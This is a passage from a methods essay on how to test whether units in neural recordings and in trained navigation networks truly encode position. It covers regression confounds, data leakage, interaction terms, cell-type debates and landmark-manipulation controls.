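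Some researchers avoid interpreting weights because of omitted-variable bias. *Recurrent interactions can explain the variance in single trial responses*, for example, models neurons in the visual cortex using the stimulus, running speed and the activity of other neurons, and measures how much the error on test data grows without each term. But this does not remove the bias. If a unit responds to a poster and the model has no term for the view, position will improve the prediction even in held-out episodes, because the poster is in the same place every time.

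Head-direction neurons, which fire when an animal faces a particular way, show why a regression model should include heading as well as position. Peyrache, Schieferstein and Buzsáki (2017), in *Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code*, found that walls restrict how an animal can move and so give these neurons spurious spatial information. In one area, the post-subiculum, these neurons also conveyed real spatial information. A position-only model would have suggested spatial tuning whether the information was spurious or real.

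However, some added variables can hide the effect of position. One is the unit's own previous activation, which predicts the next one well. In simulations, Stevenson found that when a model omits an input whose values are correlated over time, a term for the neuron's past activity absorbs that input's effect, even when past activity has no influence on the neuron's firing. The same can happen to an input that is in the model. If a unit changes slowly, its last activation already reflects the agent's position, so position appears to add almost nothing. Including the activations of other units causes the same problem. In a recurrent network without noise, the previous hidden state and the current input completely determine every activation, so a model that includes all of them leaves nothing for position to explain.

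### Flexible position terms and wrong link functions

The position term usually has far more weights than any other, so it can fit variation due to other variables that the model represents too crudely. In a hypothetical example, a unit has activation 1 at speed 2 and 0 at speeds 1 and 3. The agent always moves at speed 2 in place B and splits its time equally between speeds 1 and 3 in place A. A linear speed term explains none of the variation in activation, so position appears to explain all of it. If the model has a separate weight for each speed, speed accounts for all the variation and adding position does not improve the fit.

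Many of the speed-sensitive neurons that Hardcastle and colleagues found only with the GLM fired less at high speeds or responded most at intermediate ones. The GLM could capture these responses because it divided speed into ten bins. To check whether the bins are too coarse when analyzing a network, the experimenter can double the number of bins for each confound and refit the model. If position's unique contribution shrinks, the original bins were too coarse.

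A wrong link function can also create a false position effect. Suppose a unit's baseline activation is 1, and it rises by 1 if the agent faces north and by 1 if the agent moves fast, so it is 3 when both apply. A log-link model that fits the other three cases will predict 4 for this one, because it multiplies the two effects. If the agent often runs north in one corner, the position term can correct the error by lowering the prediction there, and the unit will appear to have a dip in its position tuning there.

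*Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex* checks the link function by grouping time points by the model's weighted sum and comparing the observed firing rate in each group with the exponential of that sum. The exponential was adequate over most of the range but deviated from the observed rates in extreme and poorly sampled groups. The best link can differ even between neurons. In *Decision-related feedback in visual cortex lacks spatial selectivity*, an identity link best predicted whole-trial spike counts.

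Hardcastle and colleagues tested whether the effects of heading and position on firing rate multiply or add. They sorted each neuron's position bins into four groups by firing rate and made a heading curve for each group. The difference between the curve's highest and lowest points should grow with the group's firing rate if the effects multiply and stay the same if they add. It grew in 85 of 89 neurons. The same test works for network units, though the result may differ between layers.

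A more general check is to give the same variables to a model that can learn almost any relationship. *Modern Machine Learning as a Benchmark for Fitting Neural Responses* compares GLMs with neural networks, gradient-boosted decision trees and combinations of methods. Its datasets include recordings from rat hippocampal cells, with location and orientation as inputs. If the flexible model predicts much better than the GLM, the GLM has the wrong form. If removing position worsens the GLM's predictions but not the flexible model's, position was probably compensating for the GLM's form.

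### When neighbouring steps are in both training and test data

Randomly assigning individual time steps to the training and test data can make position seem to predict a unit's activation when the two are unrelated. Suppose an agent crosses a position bin once, in ten consecutive steps, while the unit's activation drifts slowly. A random split puts seven or eight of those steps in the training data and the rest in the test data. The model fits the bin's weight to the activation during that crossing, which is almost the same on the test steps. When this happens in many bins, the model predicts the test data very well, even though the unit's activation reflects only drift.

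*Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents* (Berg, 2025) documents this failure in agents closely related to those of ForageWorld. It used ridge regression to predict the agent's position from its 512 recurrent units, which is the opposite direction to a GLM. When the steps of one episode were split randomly into training and test sets, the regression could apparently predict where the agent would be 1,000 steps later. Hidden states were very similar at nearby steps and distinct at distant ones, so the regression could identify the time within the episode and estimate the position from neighbouring training steps.

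Berg tried two remedies. Training on up to 30 episodes raised the error, as expected if the regression had been exploiting time, but predictions 1,000 steps away were still better than they should have been. When Berg trained on the first 75% of each episode and tested on the last 25%, only predictions within about 100 steps in either direction still beat the baseline.

The long-range prediction is a useful check for a GLM too. The experimenter can replace the agent's position with its position 1,000 steps earlier, or with positions from another episode as in session permutation, and refit the model. If the substituted position contributes as much as the true one did, the train/test split is leaking information or the agent's route repeats. Holding out entire episodes prevents the leak but does not help with repeated routes.

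### Noise, significance and effect size in networks

A neuron's spikes vary even when all the measured variables stay the same, so no model can predict them perfectly. For the place cells that Stevenson analysed, the model with position, speed and heading scored only 0.31 on a scale similar to R², and there is no simple way to tell how much of the rest is noise.

Most trained networks have no such noise when run with frozen weights. The same inputs and starting state produce the same activations, so any variance that a regression model fails to explain comes from a missing variable, a wrong functional form or too little training data. In the illustration where position and heading together explain 0.45 of the variance, something else drives most of the unit's activity. If it is related to position, even the 0.07 that seems unique to position may not be due to position. It therefore makes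 sense to improve the full model until it explains nearly all the variance before interpreting any single term.

A simulator can also generate almost unlimited data, which makes statistical significance easy to reach. Berg points out that, with 8,002 steps, any correlation above 0.022 is significant at the 5% level, though such a correlation explains only about 0.05% of the variance. This threshold is too low because the calculation treats steps as independent. If the steps were equivalent to only 80 independent samples, the threshold would be about 0.22. But even with this correction, the experimenter can make very small effects significant by running more episodes. With enough episodes, forward selection based on significance will add every variable that has any effect at all, and nearly every unit will show mixed selectivity.

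Whether a neuron counts as tuned to position therefore has to depend on the size of the effect. Morimoto and colleagues required both a significant improvement on held-out data and a gain in log-likelihood of more than 1% from adding position. They set the 1% threshold using 2,444 simulated neurons, half of which had a position effect. At that threshold, the method wrongly detected an effect in fewer than 1% of the neurons without one, but it found only 48% of the real effects. It also tended to underestimate position's contribution, as one would expect when position is credited only with what the other variables can't explain.

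The right threshold for a network depends on the trajectories and the model, so their 1% is not a standard. An experimenter can set a threshold by fitting the same GLM to simulated units that respond only to confounds, like those used to check the corrected maps. The position contributions of real units should exceed those of the simulated units. The simulated units should have realistic response curves, which are easiest to get by copying them from fitted models. *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* did this with GLMs fitted to 1,133 neurons, generating artificial firing rates across 500 random trials for each. The study then removed one variable at a time and compared the effect sizes from a GLM with those from a more flexible neural-network model.

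It also helps to report the effect of position in units of activation. A position term might explain little variance because the agent rarely enters the unit's field, even if the unit's activation rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 when the agent is there. The experimenter can hold the other variables fixed and report the difference between the highest and lowest predicted activations across positions.

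### Regression analyses of navigating agents

Berg did fit a GLM to path-integrating agents, meaning agents trained to keep track of their position from their own movements, but it models their behaviour and not the activations of their units. The outcome is whether an agent returned to a food patch, and the model is

log[μ / (1 − μ)] = Xβ

where μ is the probability of a return and X contains features such as the distance to the patch and the agent's hunger. Agents were less likely to return to patches where they had eaten a lot, and more likely to return to those that were near, recently visited or associated with large errors in predicting their own position. The last result may mean that agents returned to places where their sense of position was poor, but it doesn't show that any unit encodes position.

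The results also show how much such weights depend on the details of an analysis. Berg found that agents favoured patches where they had drunk more, and that encounters with predators had no significant effect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include Berg, found that drinking had no effect and that agents clearly avoided patches with more predators. The two models contain different variables, so omitted-variable bias could explain the disagreement. But the cause is uncertain because the agents also had different types of recurrent layer and the two analyses defined a return differently.

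The stronger evidence about position comes from predicting it from the hidden state. In both studies, this worked only for agents that were also trained to output their own location. Berg also removed 90% of the weights in some agents, and position was easier to predict in these sparse networks than in dense ones. In the sparse path-integrating agent, position could be predicted nearly as well from the 50 units that contributed most to the prediction as from all 512, but no better than chance from the 50 that contributed least.

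Those 50 units may not all be tuned to position. Berg measured a unit's contribution by multiplying the size of its regression weight by the standard deviation of its activation, and a unit can score highly on this measure without depending on position. For example, if one unit's activation is position plus heading and another's is heading alone, the best way to recover position is to subtract the second from the first. Both units then have weights of equal size, although the second has no position tuning. Predicting position from the units' activations shows that the network contains position information, but finding out which units are tuned to position requires predicting each unit's activation from position.

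Network studies from 2025 and 2026 make this comparison less often. The single-unit GLMs in the 2026 account of ForageWorld use position bins, but a model with position alone could not separate position tuning from tuning to heading or elapsed time. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* describes spatially tuned units without fitting such a model. Some of its units respond to a whole branch of the maze, some to a single end point and some to a specific path. Tuning in the recurrent state can reflect the route so far, and tuning in a separate predictive state can reflect the move the network is predicting. These results suggest that a GLM for these units would need terms for the last few locations and the next move. To show position tuning, adding position to that model would have to improve its prediction of the units' activity.

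## Units that respond to combinations of variables

A regression model with one term for position and one for heading can show that both affect a unit, but it assumes that heading has the same kind of effect everywhere in the room. Suppose a room has only two places, A and B, and the agent can face only north or south. A unit has activation 1 when the agent faces north at A or south at B, and 0 otherwise. If the agent spends equal time in each combination of place and heading, the unit's average activation is 0.5 at both places and in both directions. Removing either position or heading from the model does not worsen its predictions, which suggests that the unit encodes neither, even though the two together completely determine its activation. It makes no sense to ask whether such a unit encodes position or heading, because its response to each depends on the other.

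### Additive, multiplicative and non-separable responses

Let a(x, h) be a unit's mean activation at position x and heading h. In an additive response, changing the heading raises or lowers the activation by the same amount everywhere:

a(x, h) = p(x) + d(h)

In a multiplicative response, it changes the activation by the same factor everywhere:

a(x, h) = p(x) d(h)

A non-separable response fits neither formula and needs its own value for each combination:

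a(x, h) = J(x, h)

The next table, an illustration, gives an example of each.

| Place | Additive, north | Additive, south | Multiplicative, north | Multiplicative, south | Non-separable, north | Non-separable, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The examples differ only in the value for facing north at A. Turning from south to north adds 1 to the activation in both places in the additive example and doubles it in both places in the multiplicative one. In the non-separable example, the same turn halves the activation at A and doubles it at B, so the unit responds more strongly to south at A and to north at B.

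All three are forms of mixed selectivity. Neuroscientists often call the additive form linear and the other two nonlinear, as in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020). A conjunctive response to place A and heading north is a special case of the multiplicative form, in which p(x) is zero everywhere except A and d(h) is zero for every heading except north.

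An additive input can produce a conjunctive output. Suppose a unit receives 1 when the agent is at A and 1 when it faces north, subtracts 1 from the total, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The result is 1 for north at A, 0 for south at A or north at B, and −1 for south at B, so the output is 1 for north at A and 0 otherwise. The unit is therefore additive or conjunctive depending on whether the experimenter records it before or after the nonlinearity.

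A unit whose nonlinearity never decreases can't prefer north in one place and south in another if each of its inputs depends on position alone or on heading alone. To do so, it needs some inputs that already combine position and heading, as images do. Gerlei and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a grid cell's fields prefer different headings. In their model, the cell sums inputs from several conjunctive cells, each with its own preferred heading and with fields of unequal strength, so a different heading can dominate in each field.

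### How averaging over heading hides a combination

Balanced trajectories remove false place fields, but a conjunctive unit can still look like a place unit when its activation is mapped by position. Suppose an agent visits 100 places equally often and samples eight headings equally in each. A place unit has activation 1 at place A whatever the heading, a conjunctive unit has activation 1 at A only when the agent faces north, and both have activation 0 otherwise. Averaged over headings, the place unit's activation at A is 1 and the conjunctive unit's is 0.125. Spatial information depends only on the ratio of each bin's activation to the overall mean, so both units score log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The two maps also look identical if the experimenter colours each from its own minimum to its own maximum, as is common.

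A heading curve would reveal a conjunctive unit that is active at only one of eight headings. But if a unit has eight fields, each for a different heading, its heading curve is flat and its position map shows eight ordinary fields. A simple warning sign is a map whose peak is far below the unit's highest single activations. Something other than position must then be changing the activation within the field, though not necessarily heading.

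### Testing for an interaction

The test starts with a separate activity map for each heading and speed range, using the same colour scale throughout and leaving unsampled bins blank. The maps have the same shape but different heights if the effects multiply, whereas the whole map, including the background, rises or falls if they add. Fields that move, appear or disappear between maps suggest a non-separable response.

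To measure this, the experimenter can plot one map's values against another's and fit a straight line. *Multicentric tracking of multiple agents by anterior cingulate cortex* does this with tuning curves from two conditions, and treats a slope other than 1 as a sign of multiplication and an offset other than 0 as a sign of addition. In the table above, plotting north against south gives a slope of 1 and an offset of 1 for the additive unit, and a slope of 2 and an offset of 0 for the multiplicative one. With many places, a non-separable response leaves points scattered around any line. Noise also scatters the points, and it lowers the slope, so the experimenter should compare the result with a line fitted to one half of the data from a single condition plotted against the other half.

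The next step is to add an interaction term to the GLM:

η(t) = b + P[x(t)] + H[h(t)] + J[x(t), h(t)]

J has one weight for each combination of position and heading. With 400 position bins and 18 headings, that is 7,200 weights, so it is often better to use larger position bins for J or to fit it only inside the unit's fields. J is zero for an additive response with an identity link and for a multiplicative response with a log link, so an interaction that appears with only one of these links may just mean that the link was wrong. If the preferred heading reverses between places, J is needed with any strictly increasing link function.

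The experimenter then compares how well the additive, multiplicative and full models predict held-out episodes. The full model must outperform both simpler models, because the multiplicative correction for uneven headings would already account for a purely multiplicative effect. The gain from adding J to the better of the two measures the interaction.

Every combination in the tested area needs data from several separate episodes, because the full model can't estimate the response to a combination with no data. Omitting a variable from the model can create a false interaction. For instance, if an agent moves fast when it faces north at A and south at B, but slowly otherwise, a unit that responds only to speed will appear to combine position and heading when the model omits speed. Simulating units with separable responses shows how often sampling and noise produce a false interaction, but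 it reveals the effect of an omitted variable only if the simulated units respond to that variable.

### Apparent choice signals in mouse parietal cortex

A response to a combination of position and heading can look like a response to something else. In *Decision and navigation in mouse parietal cortex*, Krumin, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained seven mice to run on a ball through a virtual corridor 110 centimetres long. A striped pattern appeared on one side wall, and the mouse earned water by turning to that side at the end. They recorded 7,646 neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that researchers have linked to navigation, movement and decisions.

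The neurons seemed to encode the mouse's choice. One group was active mainly on trials that ended in a left turn and another on trials that ended in a right turn. Within each group, the neurons were active in sequence along the corridor. Harvey, Coen and Tank had earlier reported such choice-specific sequences in a memory task.

The mice began to turn towards the chosen side well before the end of the corridor. One neuron was active when the mouse was about 60 centimetres along the corridor and heading about 20° to the right. This combination of position and heading occurred mostly on trials that ended in a right turn, but the neuron was also active when a trial with the same combination ended in a left turn.

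Krumin and colleagues described each neuron by a map over position z and heading θ:

F(z, θ) = [S(z, θ) + λF̄] / [T(z, θ) + λ]

S is the neuron's summed activity and T is the occupancy, both smoothed. F̄ is the neuron's mean activity, and λ is a small constant. Where there is plenty of data, the result is an ordinary activity map. Where there is almost none, the value approaches the mean, so an unsampled combination looks average rather than silent. They chose the amount of smoothing for each neuron by testing predictions on held-out trials.

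They compared this model with one that used position and the final choice. Near the end of the corridor, heading and choice were too closely related to separate, so they excluded every position where one predicted the other almost perfectly. In the remaining data, the position-heading model's predictions correlated better with the neurons' trial averages, by a median of 5.6 percentage points. Adding choice to position and heading raised the correlation by only 0.4 points, while adding heading to position and choice raised it by 6.1.

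This is good evidence that heading explains the apparent choice signals better than the choice itself, but weaker evidence that these neurons encode heading. Krumin and colleagues point out that a mouse's path may reflect a decision as it develops, and that posture, which they did not measure, may correlate with heading. A model based on the mouse's movements on the ball did worse, but it included only the ball's speeds. Much of the activity also remained unexplained, since the median correlation between predicted and recorded activity over time was 0.27.

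Harvey and colleagues tried to control for heading by excluding trials until the average headings on left and right trials no longer differed significantly. But a nonsignificant difference does not show that the averages were equal, and even equal averages can come from different distributions. For a network agent in a similar maze, it would be better to match the full distribution of headings at each position before testing whether a unit encodes the coming turn.

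The position-heading map can take any shape, so its success does not show whether the two effects add, multiply or interact in some other way. Finding out requires comparing it with a more restricted model.

### Position and velocity in grid cells

Warton, Ganguli and Giocomo (2026), in *Gaussian Process Inference Reveals Non-separability of Position and Velocity Tuning*, made such a comparison for grid cells. They used existing recordings from three rats that foraged in a square arena 1.5 metres wide. They divided the arena into 30 by 30 bins and velocity into five bins in each of two directions, which gave 22,500 combinations of position and velocity. The rats covered the floor fairly evenly, but in three of the four sessions they visited fewer than half of these combinations.

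To fill the gaps, Warton and colleagues used Gaussian-process regression. This method assumes that nearby bins have similar firing rates and learns from the data how quickly the similarity fades with distance. It then estimates the rate in each bin from the bins around it and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate, which is larger where data are sparse. The rival model was separable:

r(x, y, vₓ, vᵧ) = f(x, y) g(vₓ, vᵧ)

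It needs only 900 values for position and 25 for velocity. Both models were trained on four-fifths of the bins that had at least ten measurements, and each was scored by the share of variance it explained in the remaining fifth.

In the longest session, which lasted 131 minutes and covered over 90% of the combinations, the Gaussian process did better than the separable model for most cells. In the other three, which lasted 36 to 52 minutes, the two models did about equally well or the separable one did slightly better. One cell from a short session scored 0.86 with the separable model and 0.70 with the Gaussian process. With so little data, the simpler model can make better predictions even if the cell's true response is non-separable.

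The second measure was the cosine similarity between a cell's map at each velocity and its map over all velocities. This measure ignores the overall scale of the maps, so a purely multiplicative cell would have the same value at every velocity. The Gaussian process had a greater advantage in cells whose similarity varied more. The advantage exceeded 0.2 in cells where fields appeared or disappeared as velocity changed.

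As a control, Warton and colleagues simulated cells whose maps stayed the same at every velocity and ran the same analysis on them, using the rats' real paths. The real cells differed from the simulated ones only in the longest session. The evidence for non-separable tuning therefore comes from one session with one rat, although that session included three groups of grid cells.

Two features of the method may also exaggerate the effect. The separable model is a product, so a cell with purely additive tuning would count as non-separable. The study also held out single bins rather than stretches of time, so the bins around a held-out bin often contain data from the same run. The Gaussian process can use these neighbours more than the separable model can, so activity peculiar to one run might look like tuning.

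Hardcastle and colleagues compared neurons' position maps at low and high speeds and found that they differed mainly in height. The two results are compatible because this comparison ignored direction. Speed alone also made no difference to the spacing or regularity of the grids in Warton and colleagues' longest session. The direction of movement may therefore affect a grid's shape more than speed does.

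With a simulated agent, a useful check is to repeat the model comparison on subsets of episodes. If the full model's advantage keeps growing as episodes are added, a tie on the smaller subsets was probably due to too little data.

### Preferred headings that point to a location

Some non-separable responses follow a simple rule. A unit may be most active when the agent faces a particular point in the room, so that its preferred heading changes with the agent's position:

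a(x, h) = p(x) g(h − φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the direction from position x to the point, and g gives the response to the angle between that direction and the agent's heading. If the point is in the middle of the room, the unit prefers south near the north wall and north near the south wall. A heading curve for the whole room averages these preferences and may be flat. The response becomes an ordinary product if the experimenter replaces heading with the angle to the point, so whether a response is separable depends on the chosen variables.

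*Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* (Ormond and O'Keefe, 2022) describes this pattern in rats on a maze of 61 hexagonal platforms. The rat waited on one platform until two neighbouring platforms rose, then chose between them, and repeated this until it reached the goal. While waiting, it looked around in all directions, so the experimenters could measure each cell's response to headings that a rat running straight to the goal would never have.

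For each cell, they tried 986 possible points and kept the one that best accounted for its preferred headings. They corrected for uneven headings separately on each platform. The best of 986 points will often fit well by chance, so they shuffled the headings 1,000 times and repeated the whole search each time. They accepted a cell only if its tuning was stronger than in 95% of the shuffles and it also passed a test that shifted its spikes in time. Of 456 place cells, 142 (31%) passed both tests.

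The points were scattered on and off the maze but densest near the goal in four of the five rats. When the experimenters moved the goal, the points gathered around its new location. In 64% of the 28 cells that had a point both before and after the move, the point was nearer the new goal afterwards. The cells' place fields shifted only slightly, so an activity map would not have shown most of the change. When the rats foraged on the same maze with all the platforms raised, only 13% of place cells passed, and their points no longer gathered around the goal.

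Tuning to a point was stronger than ordinary heading tuning in all 142 cells. However, this comparison favors the point model, because choosing the best of many points gives it more freedom to fit the data. The response to the moved goal is better evidence, since ordinary heading tuning does not explain why the points would follow the goal.

Jercog, Ahmadian and colleagues, in *Heading direction with respect to a reference point modulates place-cell activity*, fitted a similar model to 697 neurons from mice foraging in a box 50 centimetres wide. They multiplied each neuron's position map by

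1 + g cos(θ − θₚ)

where θ is the angle between the mouse's heading and the direction to the point, θₚ is the preferred angle and g is the strength of the effect. About a third of the neurons had points far outside the box. The direction to a distant point is nearly the same from everywhere in the box, so these neurons behaved like ordinary heading-modulated neurons. A small place field causes a similar ambiguity, because the direction to the point hardly changes within it.

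In a network, the goal and prominent landmarks are natural candidates for such a point. The experimenter can include the angle to each candidate in the GLM and check whether it predicts the unit's activity better than heading in the room does. The experimenter can then move the goal and check whether the preferred headings follow it.

### Cell types or mixed selectivity

Researchers disagree about how to label neurons that respond to several variables. Some name a neuron after the variable or pattern that dominates its response. Moser, Moser and McNaughton (2017), in *Spatial representation in the hippocampal formation*, describe "a zoo of cell types" that includes grid, border and heading cells. They treat these types as distinct, noting that a border cell never turns into a grid cell, but accept some overlap, such as border cells that fire only when the animal runs in one direction. *Microcircuits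 for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* takes a similar view and contrasts the medial entorhinal cortex with most other higher-order brain areas, where single neurons respond to many variables.

On another view, mixed selectivity is normal and the named cell types are partly a product of how researchers select cells. Hardcastle and colleagues found that 42% of grid cells, 86% of border cells, 80% of heading cells and 83% of speed cells encoded more than one of position, heading and speed. *Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation* reports mixed selectivity in 162 of the 174 marmoset hippocampal neurons that encoded any of the tested variables.

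If neurons fall into distinct types, their scores for each variable should form clusters with few neurons in between, neurons that combine variables should be rarer than expected by chance, and a neuron should keep its label when behaviour changes. If mixed selectivity is the norm, scores should vary continuously, combinations should be at least as common as expected by chance, and labels should depend more on the conditions.

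Cell-type scores mostly support mixed selectivity. *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex during navigation* describes the scores for grid, border, heading and cue cells as varying continuously. When Hardcastle and colleagues grouped response curves by variable and by the combination of variables each neuron encoded, only 4 of 32 groups formed significant clusters. Grid, heading and speed cells did cluster, but the criteria that define those types already select neurons with similar curves.

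By a rough estimate from Hardcastle and colleagues' counts, about 135 of the 794 neurons would encode both position and heading if the two were independent. The actual number was 163, so the combination was somewhat more common than chance. But grid cells were less likely than other position-encoding neurons to encode more than one variable (42% against 66%), which gives some support to the idea of a specialised cell type. *Angular and linear speed cells in the parahippocampal circuits* found that the overlap between properties was consistent with independent assignment in most layers. Layer II of the medial entorhinal cortex was a similar exception, with only 3% of cells combining position or heading with a speed signal, compared with 18% overall.

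Labels also changed with running speed. Hardcastle and colleagues matched slow and fast periods for position, heading, amount of data and number of spikes, then classified the same 234 neurons in each. They found 62 neurons that encoded both position and heading at low speeds, and 99 at high speeds. Tuning was mostly stronger at high speeds, so some neurons may already have encoded both variables at low speeds, but too weakly to reach significance.

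The number of neurons counted as tuned can depend heavily on the threshold. According to *Coordinating Cognition*, researchers originally classified about 15% of medial entorhinal neurons as speed cells, while later estimates of speed-modulated neurons range from 30% to 80%. Counts of neurons tuned to a point also vary. Jercog and colleagues reported that 70% of neurons were more strongly tuned in the real data than in shuffled data, but about half would pass that comparison by chance. Ormond and O'Keefe used a much stricter test and found 13% during foraging, though the species and environments also differed.

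The number of units classed as having mixed selectivity depends on the threshold. Suppose a network has 100 place units, and heading's unique contribution is spread evenly across them, from 0 to 0.2 of the variance. With a threshold of 0.01, 95 units count as having mixed selectivity. With a threshold of 0.1, 50 do, and with 0.18, only 10 do. The data give no reason to prefer one threshold over another.

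For network units, the distributions of each variable's contribution and of the contribution from their interaction are therefore more informative than counts of each unit type. "Place unit" can still be shorthand for a unit in which position contributes most, as long as the other contributions are reported with it.

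## Telling position apart from what is visible there

An agent's view is harder to separate from its position than heading or speed is, because in an unchanging room position and heading together determine the image. Sampling every heading equally in every place therefore removes the bias from uneven headings but not the effect of the view. Suppose a lamp hangs in one corner of a room, and a unit responds to the average brightness of the image. If the corner looks brighter whichever way the agent faces, the unit will have a compact place field under the lamp that is the same at every heading. A regression with terms for position, heading, speed and step number will attribute the unit's response entirely to position.

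Adding the image to the regression can hide real position tuning. If every combination of place and heading produces a different image, a flexible model can work out the position from the image. Suppose a unit responds only to position, with activation 1 at place A and 0 at place B. The image alone explains all the variance in its activation, so position's unique contribution is zero.

The same difficulty arises in studies of the human brain. *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code* (2018) argues that if places contain unique visible cues, any response that varies with place could be a response to the cues. It found possible visual confounds in all four brain-imaging studies that had claimed to detect a place code. To separate position from view, an experimenter has to change the room, the images or the network.

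### Place-like units in object-recognition networks

Images alone can produce many units that resemble place cells. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love tested networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. These networks have no memory and receive no signals about movement. A simulated agent occupied a square area 2 units wide inside a virtual laboratory of about 6 by 11 units. At each of 289 locations, the agent turned through 24 headings, 15° apart, and the network processed each view as a separate image.

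Luo and colleagues used two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which apply small filters across the whole image, and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and learns how to combine them. They tested each network with weights trained on object recognition and with random weights.

They classified the units by criteria from neuroscience. A unit counted as a place unit only if it had a field that covered at least 10 pixels of its map and at most half the map's area. For heading, they represented each of the 24 headings as an arrow whose length was the unit's mean activity at that heading, then measured the length of the average arrow. For borders, they compared the activity within three bins of each wall with the activity in the centre, and required a score above 0.5. Many units in every layer of VGG-16 met at least one criterion, and most units showed mixed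 selectivity, often for place and heading together.

Luo and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the agent's location, heading and distance to the nearest wall from the units' activations. They trained the regression on views from 30% of the locations and tested it on other locations. Its errors were much smaller than those from guessing at random or always guessing the centre. The untrained networks also beat these baselines, although the untrained VGG-16 was less accurate than the trained one.

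The regression could do well by interpolating between similar images, because the agent's area covered only about 6% of the laboratory floor and the view changed little from one grid point to the next. With 30% of locations in the training set, an interior location has about a 94% chance of having at least one of its eight neighbours in that set (1 − 0.7⁸). *Visual Place Cell Encoding* (2025) relies on the same gradual change in view. It produces graded place-like responses by clustering images by appearance, without learning anything about movement or sequence.

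In a final test, Luo and colleagues removed the units with the highest place, heading or border scores and retrained the regression on the rest. The errors barely changed, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest regression weights raised the errors more, but the remaining units still carried some spatial information. Luo and colleagues concluded that the cell types are superfluous. However, because they retrained the regression each time, the test shows only that other units could replace the place-like ones, which may still have contributed before they were removed.

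### The reviewers' objections

In the comments eLife published with the paper, one of the three reviewers objected that few of the place units had fields independent of heading, and thought the border units might be responding to the view of a wall from a particular angle. The heading units' activity also varied across the room, which suggests that they responded to particular visual features. The activity of most heading cells in the brain varies little with position once the analysis allows for uneven sampling.

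The reviewer also considered the criteria for place tuning looser than those in animal studies, which commonly use a measure such as spatial information. The objection seems right, because the criteria allow a field to cover up to half the room, and a field that large could be little more than a gradual increase in activity towards one side.

Another reviewer pointed out that all the results came from one room, where the nearby walls had strong patterns that differed between views. Simple filters might identify a location from those patterns but fail in a plainer room. The reviewer also noted that spatial cells in rodents keep their tuning in darkness, whereas the networks' place units would presumably lose theirs without images.

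Luo and colleagues replied that their networks were null models, not models of the brain. They argued that researchers who claim to have found a special cell type should first show that it doesn't also appear in a system with no spatial purpose. This answers the objection about darkness, since a null model doesn't have to reproduce everything place cells do. It does not answer the objection about the criteria, because a null model is a fair comparison only when both systems have to pass the same test.

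They planned to blur the images to match rodent vision, vary the room and test whether the units' fields change between environments. The eLife version is marked "Not revised" and does not contain these experiments.

### Untrained networks and visual encoders as baselines

For a network trained to navigate, the null model should have the same architecture and inputs. The experimenter makes several copies of the network with new random weights, drawn the same way as its initial weights, runs them on the same paths as the trained network, and scores the units in every network with the same thresholds.

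Comparing the trained network with untrained copies is most useful for units that have already passed the other tests. In a hypothetical example, 60% of the trained network's units have place fields, compared with 45% in the untrained copies, which is weak evidence that training produced them. If 30% of the trained units but only 2% of the untrained ones have fields that are independent of heading, training clearly made a difference. But it may not have produced position tuning, since it could also create units that respond to brightness.

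An untrained recurrent network may be too weak a baseline, because its memory of earlier steps can fade quickly or become disordered. A second baseline is the trained visual encoder alone, the layers that process the image before the recurrent layer. A third connects the trained encoder to an untrained recurrent layer, which shows what arbitrary mixing of good visual features over time can produce.

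If a recurrent unit is tuned to the view, the encoder's current output should predict its activation well, and some encoder units may already have similar fields. If the unit is tuned to position and relies on memory, the encoder should predict its activation poorly wherever the current image is ambiguous. But in a room where every place looks different, the encoder may also predict a true place unit well, for the same reason that Luo and colleagues could predict location from object-recognition networks. A poor prediction is therefore more informative than a good one, provided the predictive model is flexible enough.

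Removing vision from training gives the reverse control. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent agents to reach a given point using only signals about their own movement. Visual input cannot explain any map in these agents' memory, but heading, speed and elapsed time still could.

### Moving, removing and hiding landmarks

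Changing what the agent sees, while keeping its path and the network's weights the same, directly tests whether a unit responds to position or to what is visible there. The table gives the expected results for a recurrent network that also receives signals about the agent's movement.

| Change | Position-tuned unit | View-tuned unit |
|---|---|---|
| Move one landmark | Field stays, or shifts together with other units' fields | Field moves to where the landmark now looks as it did before |
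| Rotate the landmarks during an episode | Field stays at first, then may rotate with the others | Field rotates at once |
| Remove one landmark | Field stays | Field weakens or disappears if the unit responded to that landmark |
| Blank the image | Field persists, then blurs as tracking errors build up | Field disappears at once |
| Make two places look alike | Active at one place | Equally active at both |
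| Make one place look different on two visits | Field stays | Field changes |

The predictions for the position-tuned unit assume that the network's position estimate stays accurate after the landmark moves. If the estimate depends on the landmark, it will shift, and true place fields will shift with it. Comparing many units can distinguish this shift from separate responses to the sight of the landmark. The reviewer who questioned Luo and colleagues' heading units described the equivalent evidence from heading cells in the brain. When a prominent cue rotates, all the cells' preferred headings rotate together, including those of cells that respond when the animal faces away from the cue. Separate responses to the sight of the cue could not produce this pattern. In a network, the experimenter can therefore check the fields from which the moved landmark is out of sight. If they shift by the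 same amount as the rest, a shared estimate of position or heading has probably moved.

If the experimenter rotates everything visible, along with the agent's starting position and heading, before the episode starts, a network that receives only images gets the same input as it would without the rotation, so every field will rotate with the room, whatever the units encode. Rotating the landmarks partway through an episode makes them conflict with the network's memory, and rotating only some of them makes them conflict with one another.

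When the image is blank, a view-tuned unit may be moderately active at every position, so the experimenter should look for a flat activation map rather than zero activation. A recurrent unit can also hold a trace of the last image for a few steps. Separate maps for different numbers of steps after the blank begins will show whether a field outlasts this trace. A network without memory will always fail the blank-image test, and one that never received blank images in training may fail only because the input is unfamiliar.

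### Visual cues and heading tuning in rats

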